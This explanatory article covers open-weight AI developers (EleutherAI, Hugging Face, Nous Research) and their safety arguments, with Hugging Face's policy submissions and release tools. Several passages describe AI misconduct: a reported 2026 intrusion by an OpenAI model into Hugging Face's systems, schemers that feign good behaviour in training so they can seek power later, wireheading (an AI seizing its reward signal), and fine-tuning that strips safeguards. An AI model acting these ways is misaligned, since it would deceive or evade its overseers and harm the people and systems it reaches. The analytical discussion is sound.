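# Open-source AI developers and the AI safety debate: EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research

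## The groups and the terms of the debate

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish their models so that anyone can download, run and change them, while others keep their models on their own computers and sell access. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research favor publication. EleutherAI is a research non-profit, Hugging Face is a company whose website hosts other people's models, and Nous Research is a venture-funded start-up.

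Publishing a model matters to the AI safety debate for two opposing reasons. Outsiders can look for faults in a published model without asking its maker, but they can also remove its safeguards against misuse, and the maker cannot recall it. The three groups differ in their views of AI risk, and the organisations that work on AI safety also disagree among themselves.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

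A language model is a calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that could come next. The calculation uses numbers called weights, which start out random. Training software feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the word that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned.

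A model's weights are expensive to train but cost almost nothing to copy, because they are ordinary computer files. GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest open-source language model when EleutherAI published it in early 2022, has about 20 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up some 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) put OpenAI's spending on GPT-3, a 2020 model, at $4.6 million, and the training cost of Google's Gemini at an estimated $191 million.

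Customers of a closed service send requests to the provider, whose computers run the model and return the answers. The weights, as AI News put it, "never leave the vendor's infrastructure". The provider can therefore screen requests, suspend accounts or replace the model. Another developer can still reproduce some of a closed model's ability by collecting its answers and training a second model on them, a technique called distillation.

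Anyone who has a model's weights can read every number in them and use software to record what each part of the model does while it works on a question. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, usually requires this access.

Anyone who has the weights can also alter the model, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model and costs far less than the original training. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal vocabulary or a hospital's way of writing notes. It can also remove safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A developer can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests or by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. But a filter that checks requests and answers on the provider's servers is a separate program, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave it out.

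Users can also run an open-weight model offline, where nobody else can see or refuse their requests. Hugging Face (2025), in its advice to the White House on AI policy, recommended open-weight models for "air-gapped" settings, meaning computers with no outside connection. The company ran into the restrictions on closed models itself in July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into its systems. It said that it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because the closed ones restrict cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026).

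Anyone who downloads a model can also keep it for ever. A bank, for example, can go on using exactly the version it tested, whereas the provider of a closed service may change or retire its model. Release is permanent for the developer too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of published weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

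### Open-weight and open-source models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and training code are public. Open-source AI, in the strict sense, involves releasing more than the weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. The definition requires the weights, the code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that allow any use. Developers may keep data private if they cannot lawfully share it.

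Meta's Llama models are open-weight. Meta published the weights but not the training data, and its licence sets conditions, such as requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is open-source, since Ai2 published its data and training methods along with the weights. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, described Ai2's Olmo series in November 2025 as "fully open" and said that many American labs release their work under more restrictive licences.

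The difference determines which questions an outsider can answer. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, gave examples in a statement to a US Senate forum on AI, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*. Because EleutherAI publishes its training data, she wrote, writers can check whether their work is in it, and researchers can tell whether a model's output is invented or draws on text it was trained on. With only the weights, both groups would have to guess. She also observed that even companies that still release finished models were starting to withhold information about how they trained them.

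Many people in the field say "open source" when they mean open weights. The July 2026 letter is about open weights, for example, but AsiaOne used the phrase "open-source AI models" in its headline about the letter.

### The three groups

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as an online group trying to reproduce GPT-3 in the open, and now does research and maintains tools that other researchers use. It has released the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed training text, and Pythia, a set of models with copies saved at many points during training. Safety is one of its three areas of work. It has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. When it became a non-profit in 2023, The Decoder listed AI and computing companies among its funders, including Stability AI, Hugging Face and CoreWeave. By February 2025 its funders also included two philanthropies,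 Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, and its annual budget was under $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Biderman had by then turned down a venture capitalist who promised to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its non-profit status.

Hugging Face, founded in 2016, runs the most widely used website for sharing models and datasets, and writes software libraries for working with them. Most of the models on the site come from others, so the company acts largely as a host, deciding what to allow, label and take down. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reported 18 million developers, more than 200,000 companies and over three million models on the platform in September 2026, when the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy it. The company has raised venture capital and sells services to businesses.

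Nous Research dates from 2023. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports that it began by fine-tuning Llama. Its best-known product is now Hermes Agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Nous also calls its family of language models Hermes. The company also works on decentralised training, which means training one model on computers in many places linked by ordinary internet connections. The Block's *Paradigm leads $50 million Series A round* described a plan to pay people in digital tokens for lending idle computing power to such training. Solana's job-board listing, *Nous Research*, gives a range of 11 to 50 employees, but this may be out of date, since the company was advertising 13 open positions on its own site.

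| | EleutherAI | Hugging Face | Nous Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2020 (non-profit since 2023) | 2016 | 2023 |
| Legal form | Non-profit research institute | Company | Start-up company |
| Main output | Research, training data, open models, evaluation tools | Hosting platform, software libraries | Hermes models and agent, decentralised training software |
| Main funding | Grants from philanthropies and AI companies | Venture capital and sales to businesses; Nvidia has agreed to buy it | Venture capital |
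| Current size | 15 full- and part-time staff | 18 million developers, over 3 million models | 11–50 employees (listing); reported value $1.5 billion |

The bottom row mixes staff, users and money because the groups publish different kinds of figures. Nous claims that people have cloned Hermes Agent more than 24 million times. Each clone is a copy of the code, and one person or automated system can make many, so this figure doesn't show how many users it has.

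### Other advocates of openness

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and Ai2, a research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, argue for openness as non-profits with public missions. Meta, Nvidia, the French developer Mistral and venture investors such as Andreessen Horowitz also have commercial reasons. Shepard (2026) noted that wider use of open models could raise chip sales for firms like Nvidia, and AsiaOne reported that other business leaders resented the price of closed models and the controls built into them.

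All of these except Ai2 signed the July letter, as did EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Nous Research. Microsoft's published list of signatories had more than 270 names by 3 August 2026. It includes Google and OpenAI, which keep their strongest models closed, and LeMagIT's *Défense de l’IA open weight* (2026) found that Anthropic was the only large maker of language models missing. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what an organisation thinks about AI risk. Signatories commit to opposing "premature restrictions" on open models, but they may disagree about which restrictions would be premature.

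### Safety organisations and three movements

An AI safety organisation works mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, through research, evaluation or campaigning. Such harm ranges from AI helping with a cyberattack to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future, the possibility of which is called existential risk. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. One of the first such organisations, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, opened in the United States in 2000. Funding grew in 2015, when, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Open Philanthropy began to grant tens of millions of dollars for research on AI's risks and potential, and Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute.

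The definition leaves borderline cases. EleutherAI does safety research, but it also builds open models and tools for their own sake. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many safety researchers but are still developers with products to sell.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. It developed around Oxford from 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity. EA donors fund a large amount of work on AI risk, much of it through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

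In this debate, rationalists are the community around the internet forum LessWrong, where much early writing on AI risk appeared. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started the forum in 2009 to teach clearer reasoning. The name has little to do with the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a loose online movement that wants faster technical progress and opposes most limits on AI. Pseudonymous posters on Twitter launched it in 2022 and named it as a play on effective altruism.

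### Where the sides part

EleutherAI thinks it is crucial that independent researchers can study powerful systems as companies deploy them. The July signatories go further and call openness possibly "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". The value of open access for safety research depends largely on whether useful work requires the weights of the newest models, or could be done with older and smaller models or supervised access to a closed one.

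The danger a release adds is usually called its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It depends on the baseline, which is what people could do without the release. A model that can help an attacker adds little risk if an equally capable one is already public, but may add a lot if it is the first of its kind. People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about its marginal risk because they use different baselines.

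Once a model's weights are released, anyone who has them can try to train its safeguards away. Biderman doubted that closed services had solved the problem either, and called their filters "much better at making models look safe than actually be safe". EleutherAI now develops safeguards for open-weight models that are supposed to withstand fine-tuning, which suggests that ordinary ones do not.

The debate is partly about who should hold power over AI. EleutherAI objects to leaving decisions about the technology to the employees of a few companies that develop it for profit. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI" (quoted in Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*). *Office Manager*, a Nous Research job advertisement, gives the company's mission as putting powerful AI "in the hands of the many rather than the privileged few". The opposite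 worry is that nobody will be in charge. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, argued on 17 July 2026 that open models become ungovernable once they are public, as LeMagIT reported. OpenAI signed the letter for open weights soon afterwards.

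## EleutherAI's case for open models as a safety measure

EleutherAI has argued since 2021 that publishing language models can make AI safer. The founders who first made that argument left to work on alignment elsewhere, and one of them, Connor Leahy, later campaigned against building AI that surpasses humans. Before EleutherAI existed, he had decided out of caution not to publish a model of his own.

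### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a copy and said he would release it. In June he dropped the plan after talking with OpenAI staff, and explained why in an essay, *The Hacker Learns to Trust*. He was more concerned about the precedent than about GPT-2 itself. He argued that somebody would eventually build a model that really was dangerous, and that developers needed to be in the habit of withholding such models by then. He thought they were unlikely to form that habit if an outsider published a copy every time a company withheld a model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November.

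In 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and again withheld the weights. That July, Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened a Discord server for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3, and this time they meant to publish the result. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. The members wanted the public to be able to use and study a model of GPT-3's ability, so that its dangers "would not be hidden behind closed doors".

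Anyone could join the server and become a member by calling themselves one. The group talked about AI risk more than similar collectives did. It ran reading groups on alignment and published blog posts about it, whereas Phang and colleagues found little or no interest in alignment or existential risk at BigScience and LAION, two other open research projects of the time. Those projects had still taken some precautions, such as a licence that took account of possible harms and a detector for sexual images.

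### Why release a large language model

EleutherAI's 2021 blog post *Why Release a Large Language Model?* replied to people who thought the group's project was unsafe. The group described AI safety as possibly the most important problem to work on. It had concluded that publishing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm, because researchers could then do safety work on it.

The group argued that some of that work requires the weights of a large model. The first AI able to transform society might be a bigger version of existing language models, built without new scientific insight. If so, researchers could start studying it early through its predecessors. They would need large models because some abilities, such as learning a task from a few examples in a prompt, become noticeable only at that scale. Interpretability researchers also have to look inside the model, which a closed service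 does not allow. EleutherAI was confident that models the size of GPT-3 could not end the world, since GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe. It wanted researchers to do this work before models became truly dangerous.

The benefit depends on researchers using the models, and at first the response was mixed. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, it offered copies saved partway through training to anyone who asked, but at the end of that year it reported that it had received no serious requests. Its next set of models, Pythia, did better. Two papers cited Pythia within a week, and Biderman later told the Senate forum that hundreds of researchers had used the group's large models. EleutherAI had designed Pythia for research from the start, which probably mattered as much as publishing it.

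The group also thought that withholding a model came too late to do much good. It estimated that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done "the moment the paper was published", because the paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by making a known design much larger. EleutherAI listed six comparable projects, among them Wudao 2.0 and HyperCLOVA, and cited OpenAI's own estimate that others would catch up in about six months at best. If volunteers could build such a model in their free time on donated computers, just about anyone could. EleutherAI also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm. Since those actors would get the technology anyway, keeping it from everyone else would only weaken the defence.

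These percentages are guesses, and EleutherAI gave no calculation for them. Its own history suggests that replication was harder than it expected. GPT-NeoX-20B came out some twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, with about a ninth as many weights. A worldwide chip shortage stopped the volunteers for months, and they could train the model only after the computing company CoreWeave built a cluster for them. According to EleutherAI, the largest public models reached GPT-3's size by the end of 2022. OpenAI's secrecy therefore delayed governments and large companies only a little, but it delayed anyone who had to wait for a free copy by about two years. EleutherAI's argument works if the most dangerous actors are also rich, but it is weaker for a small, malicious group that cannot afford to train a model.

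EleutherAI also rejected the idea that delaying releases would protect the public from machine-written propaganda. It saw language models as only the latest tool for attacking what it called the epistemic commons, the shared means by which a society works out what is true. It considered cheap troll farms and social media algorithms far more serious threats, and thought companies could put a model behind a paid service at almost no cost and claim credit for safety. It called this security through obscurity, an engineer's term for relying on an attacker's ignorance instead of a sound defence. It compared language models to Photoshop, noting that people had responded to faked photographs by studying them rather than banning the software.

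The comparison with computer security fits only partly. When researchers publish a flaw in a program, its maker can fix it. Language models can be used to exploit weaknesses in how people judge what they read, which nobody can patch. The countermeasures that EleutherAI hoped for were also slow to come. About two years later, Biderman told the Senate forum that nobody knew how to reliably detect AI-made text and images. But closed services had not prevented the problem, since their customers could generate as much text as they liked and post it anywhere.

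### The limit of one quadrillion parameters

EleutherAI said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, "say one quadrillion parameters", because nobody could know what such a system might be capable of. That is about 5,700 times as many parameters (weights) as GPT-3 has and 50,000 times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

No publicly known model exceeds the limit. Kimi K2, a Chinese model that was among the largest open-weight releases of 2025, has about one trillion parameters, a thousandth of the limit. But the number of parameters has turned out to be a poor guide to what a model can do, and EleutherAI saw an early sign of this when it trained GPT-NeoX-20B. It had planned to use about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), the same amount as GPT-3, but the model was still improving at that point, so the volunteers continued to 400 billion. A few months later DeepMind reported that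 most large models had been trained on too little text for their size, and that a smaller model trained on more text could beat them. Developers have since improved models further by training them to reason at length before answering and by giving them tools. The parameter count reflects neither these improvements nor the amount of training text.

EleutherAI's reason for its size limit would also rule out some smaller models. The group felt safe publishing a model like GPT-3 because GPT-3 was already in use and the world had seen the result. It would have had no such reassurance about a model far beyond anything in use. By this reasoning, a developer may publish a model that trails the most capable systems, such as an open-weight model that matches last year's closed ones. It should hold back the first model with some new and dangerous ability until people understand it, however few parameters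 the model has.

Today's open-weight models trail the leading models by less than EleutherAI's early ones did. In October 2026 CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who think that China's embrace of open weights is closing its capability gap with the United States. The strongest American models are mostly closed, so open models are probably gaining on closed ones as well. In 2021 EleutherAI could assume that its model would be well behind the leaders when it was released, but a developer that wants to use the same defence now has to show that its model is.

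Developers can also misjudge what they release. In July 2021 OpenAI published a set of image models after concluding that they could draw only a fixed range of subjects. Six days later a member of EleutherAI got them to draw from any written description by combining them with CLIP, another OpenAI model that measures how well a picture fits a caption. EleutherAI recounts this with pride because it gave artists and researchers a free tool that would have cost millions of dollars to train. The episode also supports the group's caution about very large models, since OpenAI had assessed its models before publishing them and still missed this use.

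### The founders' departure

Alignment began as one channel on the Discord server and became the main interest of many of the group's leaders. EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther* records that all the founders went on to do full-time alignment research at Conjecture and OpenAI. Leahy and others launched Conjecture, an alignment research start-up, in March 2022. Gao joined OpenAI and kept taking part in EleutherAI's alignment discussions.

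They had other reasons for leaving besides a disagreement about openness. According to EleutherAI, Leahy had found that volunteers will not do boring work without pay, and he wanted a more structured organisation for hard problems. He also wanted one that could keep secrets. The retrospective includes a joke that he needed employees he could legally bar from sharing "infohazards", information that does harm by spreading.

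Conjecture therefore made non-disclosure its default, though it might still publish models case by case. It played down the contrast with EleutherAI, saying that EleutherAI had never had a policy of releasing everything and had always tried to weigh the benefits and harms of each publication. It also defended EleutherAI's earlier releases. It argued that the danger of language models came from people knowing that they were possible and that they improved with size, and that giving researchers the weights would help alignment more than it would hasten dangerous AI.

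EleutherAI needed a reason to keep work private, whereas Conjecture needed a reason to publish it. Conjecture's rule guards against irreversible mistakes, because a group can publish withheld work later but can't take back what it has published. EleutherAI could not easily have adopted this rule because it talked in public. Phang and colleagues admit that such a group cannot check every conversation as carefully as a major release and has to trust its members to share information responsibly. They accepted this even though they thought that AI systems might contribute to "catastrophic or even existential risks". The drawback of Conjecture's rule is that outsiders can't check or build on work they never see.

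Leahy then moved from research policy to campaigning. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked developers to pause training systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *The Compendium* (2024), he and four others argued that companies racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, were putting humanity at risk of extinction, and urged readers to help stop them. One co-author, Gabriel Alfour, had met Leahy through EleutherAI and founded Conjecture with him. According to ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai*, Alfour also advises ControlAI, a policy non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence.

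Leahy's later view is compatible with thinking that EleutherAI was right to release its models. The group said in 2021 that models of GPT-3's size were not a threat to the world but that much larger ones might be. Its plan relied on researchers learning enough before those larger models were built, and someone who campaigns to stop them has presumably lost confidence that this will happen.

### The institute under Stella Biderman

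EleutherAI went so quiet after GPT-NeoX-20B that its members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Stella Biderman had offers from companies that build language models, but she didn't think it was right to stop working on open AI. She spent the summer of 2022 planning how to turn the group into a research institute, and it became a non-profit early the next year. The Decoder reported at the time that 20 scientists could now work for EleutherAI full time and that it had a head of alignment, Curtis Huebner. Other organisations had begun to publish large models by then, and by December 2022 GPT-NeoX-20B had gone from the largest to tied for sixth largest. EleutherAI no longer had to build models for others to study, and it spent more time studying them itself.

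In its statement on alignment, EleutherAI says it wants to "minimize existential risks posed by artificial intelligence". It describes alignment as a field without settled methods, where people propose strategies and others find flaws that are often fundamental. It therefore declined to commit to any grand plan and listed conditions for taking on a project. Contributors should be enthusiastic about the project, and EleutherAI should either be better suited to it than anyone else or be working on something others neglect. Its leaders must also believe the project will not cause a net increase in existential risk, and they promise to check this even for projects meant to improve alignment.

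That last check addresses a real problem, since methods for making a model follow instructions also make it more useful, and so more profitable to develop. EleutherAI doesn't explain how it would estimate a project's effect on existential risk, or what it would do if its members disagreed. Still, the condition goes further than the 2021 post, which was about releasing a single model.

One project it describes concerns wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. In a real system, the sensors and computers that produce the reward are part of the same world as the AI, so a capable system might interfere with them. Textbook diagrams leave this out by showing the reward arriving from outside. EleutherAI planned to modify Minetest, an open-source block-building game, to look for this behaviour in simple agents.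 It had not seen the problem in any deployed system, but worried it might appear in more capable ones.

Biderman made a different case to the Senate forum in late 2023. She called AI safety "a real and pressing issue" and titled a section of her statement "Closed Models are not Safe: Their Dangers are Just Hidden". She wrote that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test the limits of their models. She also wrote that many firms were selling AI detectors that did not work, and that experts struggled to warn people because they could not properly test privately held tools. She asked for public funding for computing power, for regulators to work with researchers on tests and standards for safety products, and for clearer copyright law, since legal uncertainty was discouraging developers from publishing their training data.

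Her evidence shows that a closed model can be unsafe without outsiders finding out, but not that publishing the same model would be safer, since users can also remove an open model's safeguards and no provider is there to correct the faults people find. She wrote about bias, reliability, public understanding and lost opportunities for science, but did not mention existential risk, which the alignment statement aims to minimise. As an example of a lost opportunity, Google built Minerva, a model for mathematics, in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use it, so EleutherAI had to reproduce the work for them.

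### Nora Belrose's arguments against AI doom

Nora Belrose began interpretability work at EleutherAI in 2022. In EleutherAI's retrospective, she wrote that too many people in the wider alignment community believed open models were bad for the world because they sped up the arrival of powerful AI or let it fall into the wrong hands. From late 2023 she also argued that the community had overestimated the danger of AI itself.

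In *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023), Belrose and Quintin Pope, another contributor to EleutherAI, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at about 1%. They argued that developers have much more power over an AI than parents and teachers have over a child. Developers can read and change every weight, run the model on the same input as often as they like, and use training to adjust all the weights directly towards the behaviour they want. Nobody can do this with a human brain, yet most people grow up to behave acceptably. Their opponents would answer that a developer may read every weight and still not understand the model well enough to know how it will act in an untested situation. Interpretability research exists to address this problem.

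In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope disputed a more specific argument, that training is likely to produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can seek power later. Proponents reason that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, while only a few amount to really wanting what its developers want. Belrose and Pope replied that the same kind of counting gives a false result elsewhere. There are vastly more ways for a model to fit its training data and fail on new data than there are ways to learn the underlying pattern. Counting would therefore predict that models hardly ever learn the pattern, but they often do.

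Their reply works against arguments based only on counting the possibilities, but it doesn't establish what training favours. Models learn general patterns because training finds some solutions more easily than others, and researchers still have to find out whether schemers are among the easier ones.

Belrose's view is hard to reconcile with the alignment statement, which treats existential risk as a main reason for EleutherAI's work. The group had warned in 2021 that its case for release did not cover everything its members believed. Belrose and the group's leaders could still agree on publishing models. People who think the danger is grave want independent researchers to be able to study it, and those who think it is slight see little harm in that.

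### EleutherAI's position in 2026

EleutherAI still describes AI as both promising and potentially dangerous. Its safety staff study deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves). Their work on safeguards that withstand fine-tuning includes Deep Ignorance, a project that kept dangerous biology texts out of the training data. EleutherAI and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, run a research programme on building safety into open-weight models from the first stage of training. EleutherAI also helped Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh found the EvalEval Coalition, which works on how to test AI systems.

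In 2021, EleutherAI argued that trying to keep language models from bad actors was futile, and did not discuss building protections into the model itself. With its work on safeguards, it now tries to limit what those actors can do with a model after downloading it.

Biderman herself seems to doubt that anyone should be building frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time. In August 2026 she appeared on *The Information Bottleneck*, the podcast of AI researchers Shwartz-Ziv and Roush. *Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck* (2026), an online collection of quotations, reports her saying that, for the greatest possible safety, nobody "should be developing frontier AI models, just full stop". The collection is secondhand and prints single sentences without the questions that led to them, so she may have qualified the remark in the conversation.

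In the quoted remark, Biderman was talking about what people should do if safety were the only goal, and she has others. In the same collection, she says that she wants to live in a democratic society and that she sees no reason to believe wide access to AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders in the long run. Her objection would rule out a new frontier model from OpenAI as much as one from a company that publishes its weights, but it would leave room for research on the smaller models that EleutherAI trains.

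She also said that she had long been more bullish about AI progress than most people, and that its recent pace had still surprised her. The collection quotes her as saying in an earlier podcast episode, The Changelog's *Open source AI* (2023), that "we got really lucky, because it wasn't that dangerous", but does not make clear what "it" was. If she meant the first large language models, the remark is less confident than the 2021 post, which argued that the absence of a catastrophe was evidence that models of that size were safe to study.

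Biderman thinks the way to a safer world is to make AIs "less agentic", that is, less able to pursue goals and act on their own.

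## Hugging Face's case for open access with documentation and rules on use

Some researchers at Hugging Face also want AI systems to act less on their own, but the company approaches openness as a host that has to decide whose models to accept and on what terms.

Hugging Face's policy staff think a model's danger depends on what its developer built it for, who can get it and how they use it. They would manage that danger through documentation, graded access and rules against particular uses, rather than a general limit on publishing weights. Hugging Face stated this view most fully in 2024, when it answered a request for comments from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency then studying open-weight models. The company wrote that most open-weight models pose risks much like those of other software. It put models built for harassment or abuse in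 a separate class and compared them to malware.

The company called non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual pictures or videos of people who did not agree to them) the most serious and pressing risk. It added that the most worrying models are far smaller than those regulators proposed to monitor, and that a moderately funded group could train one from scratch. A law aimed at the largest models would not cover them. Hugging Face expected hostile governments to build their own models rather than rely on public ones, and noted that propagandists do not always save money by replacing hired writers with a language model. It did not discuss extinction or AI escaping human control.

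Putting present harms first has a practical advantage, because people can count the cases, look for the cause and check whether a remedy worked. But when a harm has never happened, there are no cases to study. Someone who fears that an open model will help start an epidemic will not want to wait for the first case, because by then nobody could recall the weights.

### The gradient of release

Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at Hugging Face, previously worked on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), she argued that developers have more choices than "open" and "closed", and described six levels of access.

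| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access to the model | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | More capable versions over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own site or app | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own programs, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT |
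| Fully open | The weights, training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Further down the table, more people can study and adapt the model, and the developer has less control over what they do with it. Solaiman warned that outsiders cannot check a fully closed model, which also concentrates power in its developer, and that nobody can monitor every use of a fully open one. She wanted developers to choose a level of access for each system and add safeguards to suit it.

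Allowing downloads, however, is a larger step than the others because it is irreversible. Anyone unsure of a model's dangers therefore has a reason to stop just before it, and the gradient doesn't specify when a developer knows enough to go further.

In its answer to NTIA, Hugging Face distinguished between how varied the people with access are and how many of them there are. A few dozen researchers from universities, charities and several countries may find more faults than thousands of customers who are similar to one another. The company particularly wanted access for people with no ties to the developer, since they have no conflict of interest.

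### Model cards, gates, licences and moderation

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell, now chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, proposed the format with colleagues in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), while she was at Google. Visitors to a model's page on Hugging Face see the card first. The company encourages every developer to write one and told NTIA that it requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads.

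Model cards mainly prevent honest mistakes. A hospital can learn from a card that a model has never been tested on medical notes, and choose a different model. A card doesn't stop someone who wants to do harm, and its accuracy depends on the developer, who usually writes it. Hugging Face itself warned NTIA that developers may unintentionally understate their models' limits.

Developers can also gate a download, requiring visitors to give their contact details and accept conditions before they get the files. Developers can approve requests automatically or one by one. Gating suits models with a narrow group of legitimate users. StarPII, for example, finds personal information in computer code. The BigCode project, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, used it to clean training data, but a thief could use it to collect names and passwords. Gating can't stop people from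 sharing the files once they have them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) allow people to use, change and share a model but forbid certain uses. The BigScience project released its multilingual model BLOOM under one in 2022. The licence forbids using the model to give medical advice or to spread falsehoods to harm others, and anyone who passes on a modified version must keep the restrictions. These restrictions mean BLOOM is not open-source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. They can influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous abuser has little to fear, because the licensor would have to discover the abuse, identify the person and sue.

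The fourth tool is moderation. Hugging Face forbids models made to cause harm or to exploit people without their consent, and it can attach warnings, restrict downloads or remove a model. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from a 4chan message board known for racist abuse and uploaded the result, GPT-4chan. Hugging Face first kept the model up with warnings, then blocked downloads. It told NTIA that it had also acted against models that imitate a person's voice or likeness without permission.

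Moderators can assess a model, but they can't assess what people do with copies on their own computers. They can also miss models, even ones that contribute to the harm the company ranks first. In July 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 image models made to reproduce real people's likenesses, which users had moved there from another site, Civitai. Takedowns still matter because many people will not look beyond the largest platform. But Hugging Face conceded that a model is much harder to update or remove when people share it directly between their computers.

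All four tools work better against careless or casual users than against a determined attacker, who needs only one copy of the model. Hugging Face replied that closed services may not stop that attacker either. It argued that an open-weight model can be riskier than a hosted one when three conditions hold: the attacker needs fine-tuning that the hosted service does not offer, software can easily recognise the harmful output, and the service's safeguards withstand simple tricks. For instance, a provider's filter gives little protection against fraudulent emails if it cannot tell them from ordinary ones. The test is useful, but its result changes as safeguards improve, so a comparison made in 2024 may not hold for a later model.

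### What the company asked of Washington

NTIA's questions followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Hugging Face doubted that this threshold, or any other single number, would reliably indicate what a model can do. It also thought developers would adapt their training to stay below a limit. It suggested that developers start with voluntary reports on the tests they have run, provided that others can repeat those tests. It wanted any later requirements to depend on how people use a model and how its developer deploys it.

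The company did ask for some firm rules, namely strong transparency requirements for all commercial AI products and extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that run on very large amounts of cloud computing. The extra scrutiny would fall mostly on the big closed services, which compete with the open models on Hugging Face's site, but the company justified it by the number of people such services reach. It also asked the government to fund the standards agency NIST and to give independent researchers computing power and access to models. It admitted that nobody had a standard method for weighing the benefits of a release against its risks.

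In March 2025 Hugging Face wrote to the Trump White House about its planned AI action plan. The submission, signed by Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Solaiman, had three themes: support for open-source AI, efficient and reliable adoption, and security and standards. They asked the government to expand the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives researchers computing power and data, and to reserve some publicly funded computers for open-source projects. They proposed tax incentives for organisations that contribute to public datasets, because publishers were selling their archives to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars. They also suggested energy ratings for AI models, like those for household appliances.

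On security, they asked for better documentation and for testing partnerships between government and industry that favour open test data. They wrote much more about American leadership and economic growth than a year earlier, and did not mention intimate imagery or gated downloads, which had been prominent then. This may reflect the audience as much as a change of mind, since a new administration was in office and the White House was asking for a plan to promote AI.

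Their main economic claim, that $4 billion invested in open systems could generate $8 trillion in value, was weak. The figures match those in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, which Hugging Face had cited to NTIA. Those economists compared the cost of writing widely used open-source software once with what companies would pay if each had to write it for itself. The comparison is evidence of large savings from existing software, but it does not predict the return on new spending on open AI.

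### A demand for restraint from the ethics researchers

A month before he signed the White House submission, Ghosh and his Hugging Face colleagues Mitchell, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a paper whose title states its conclusion.

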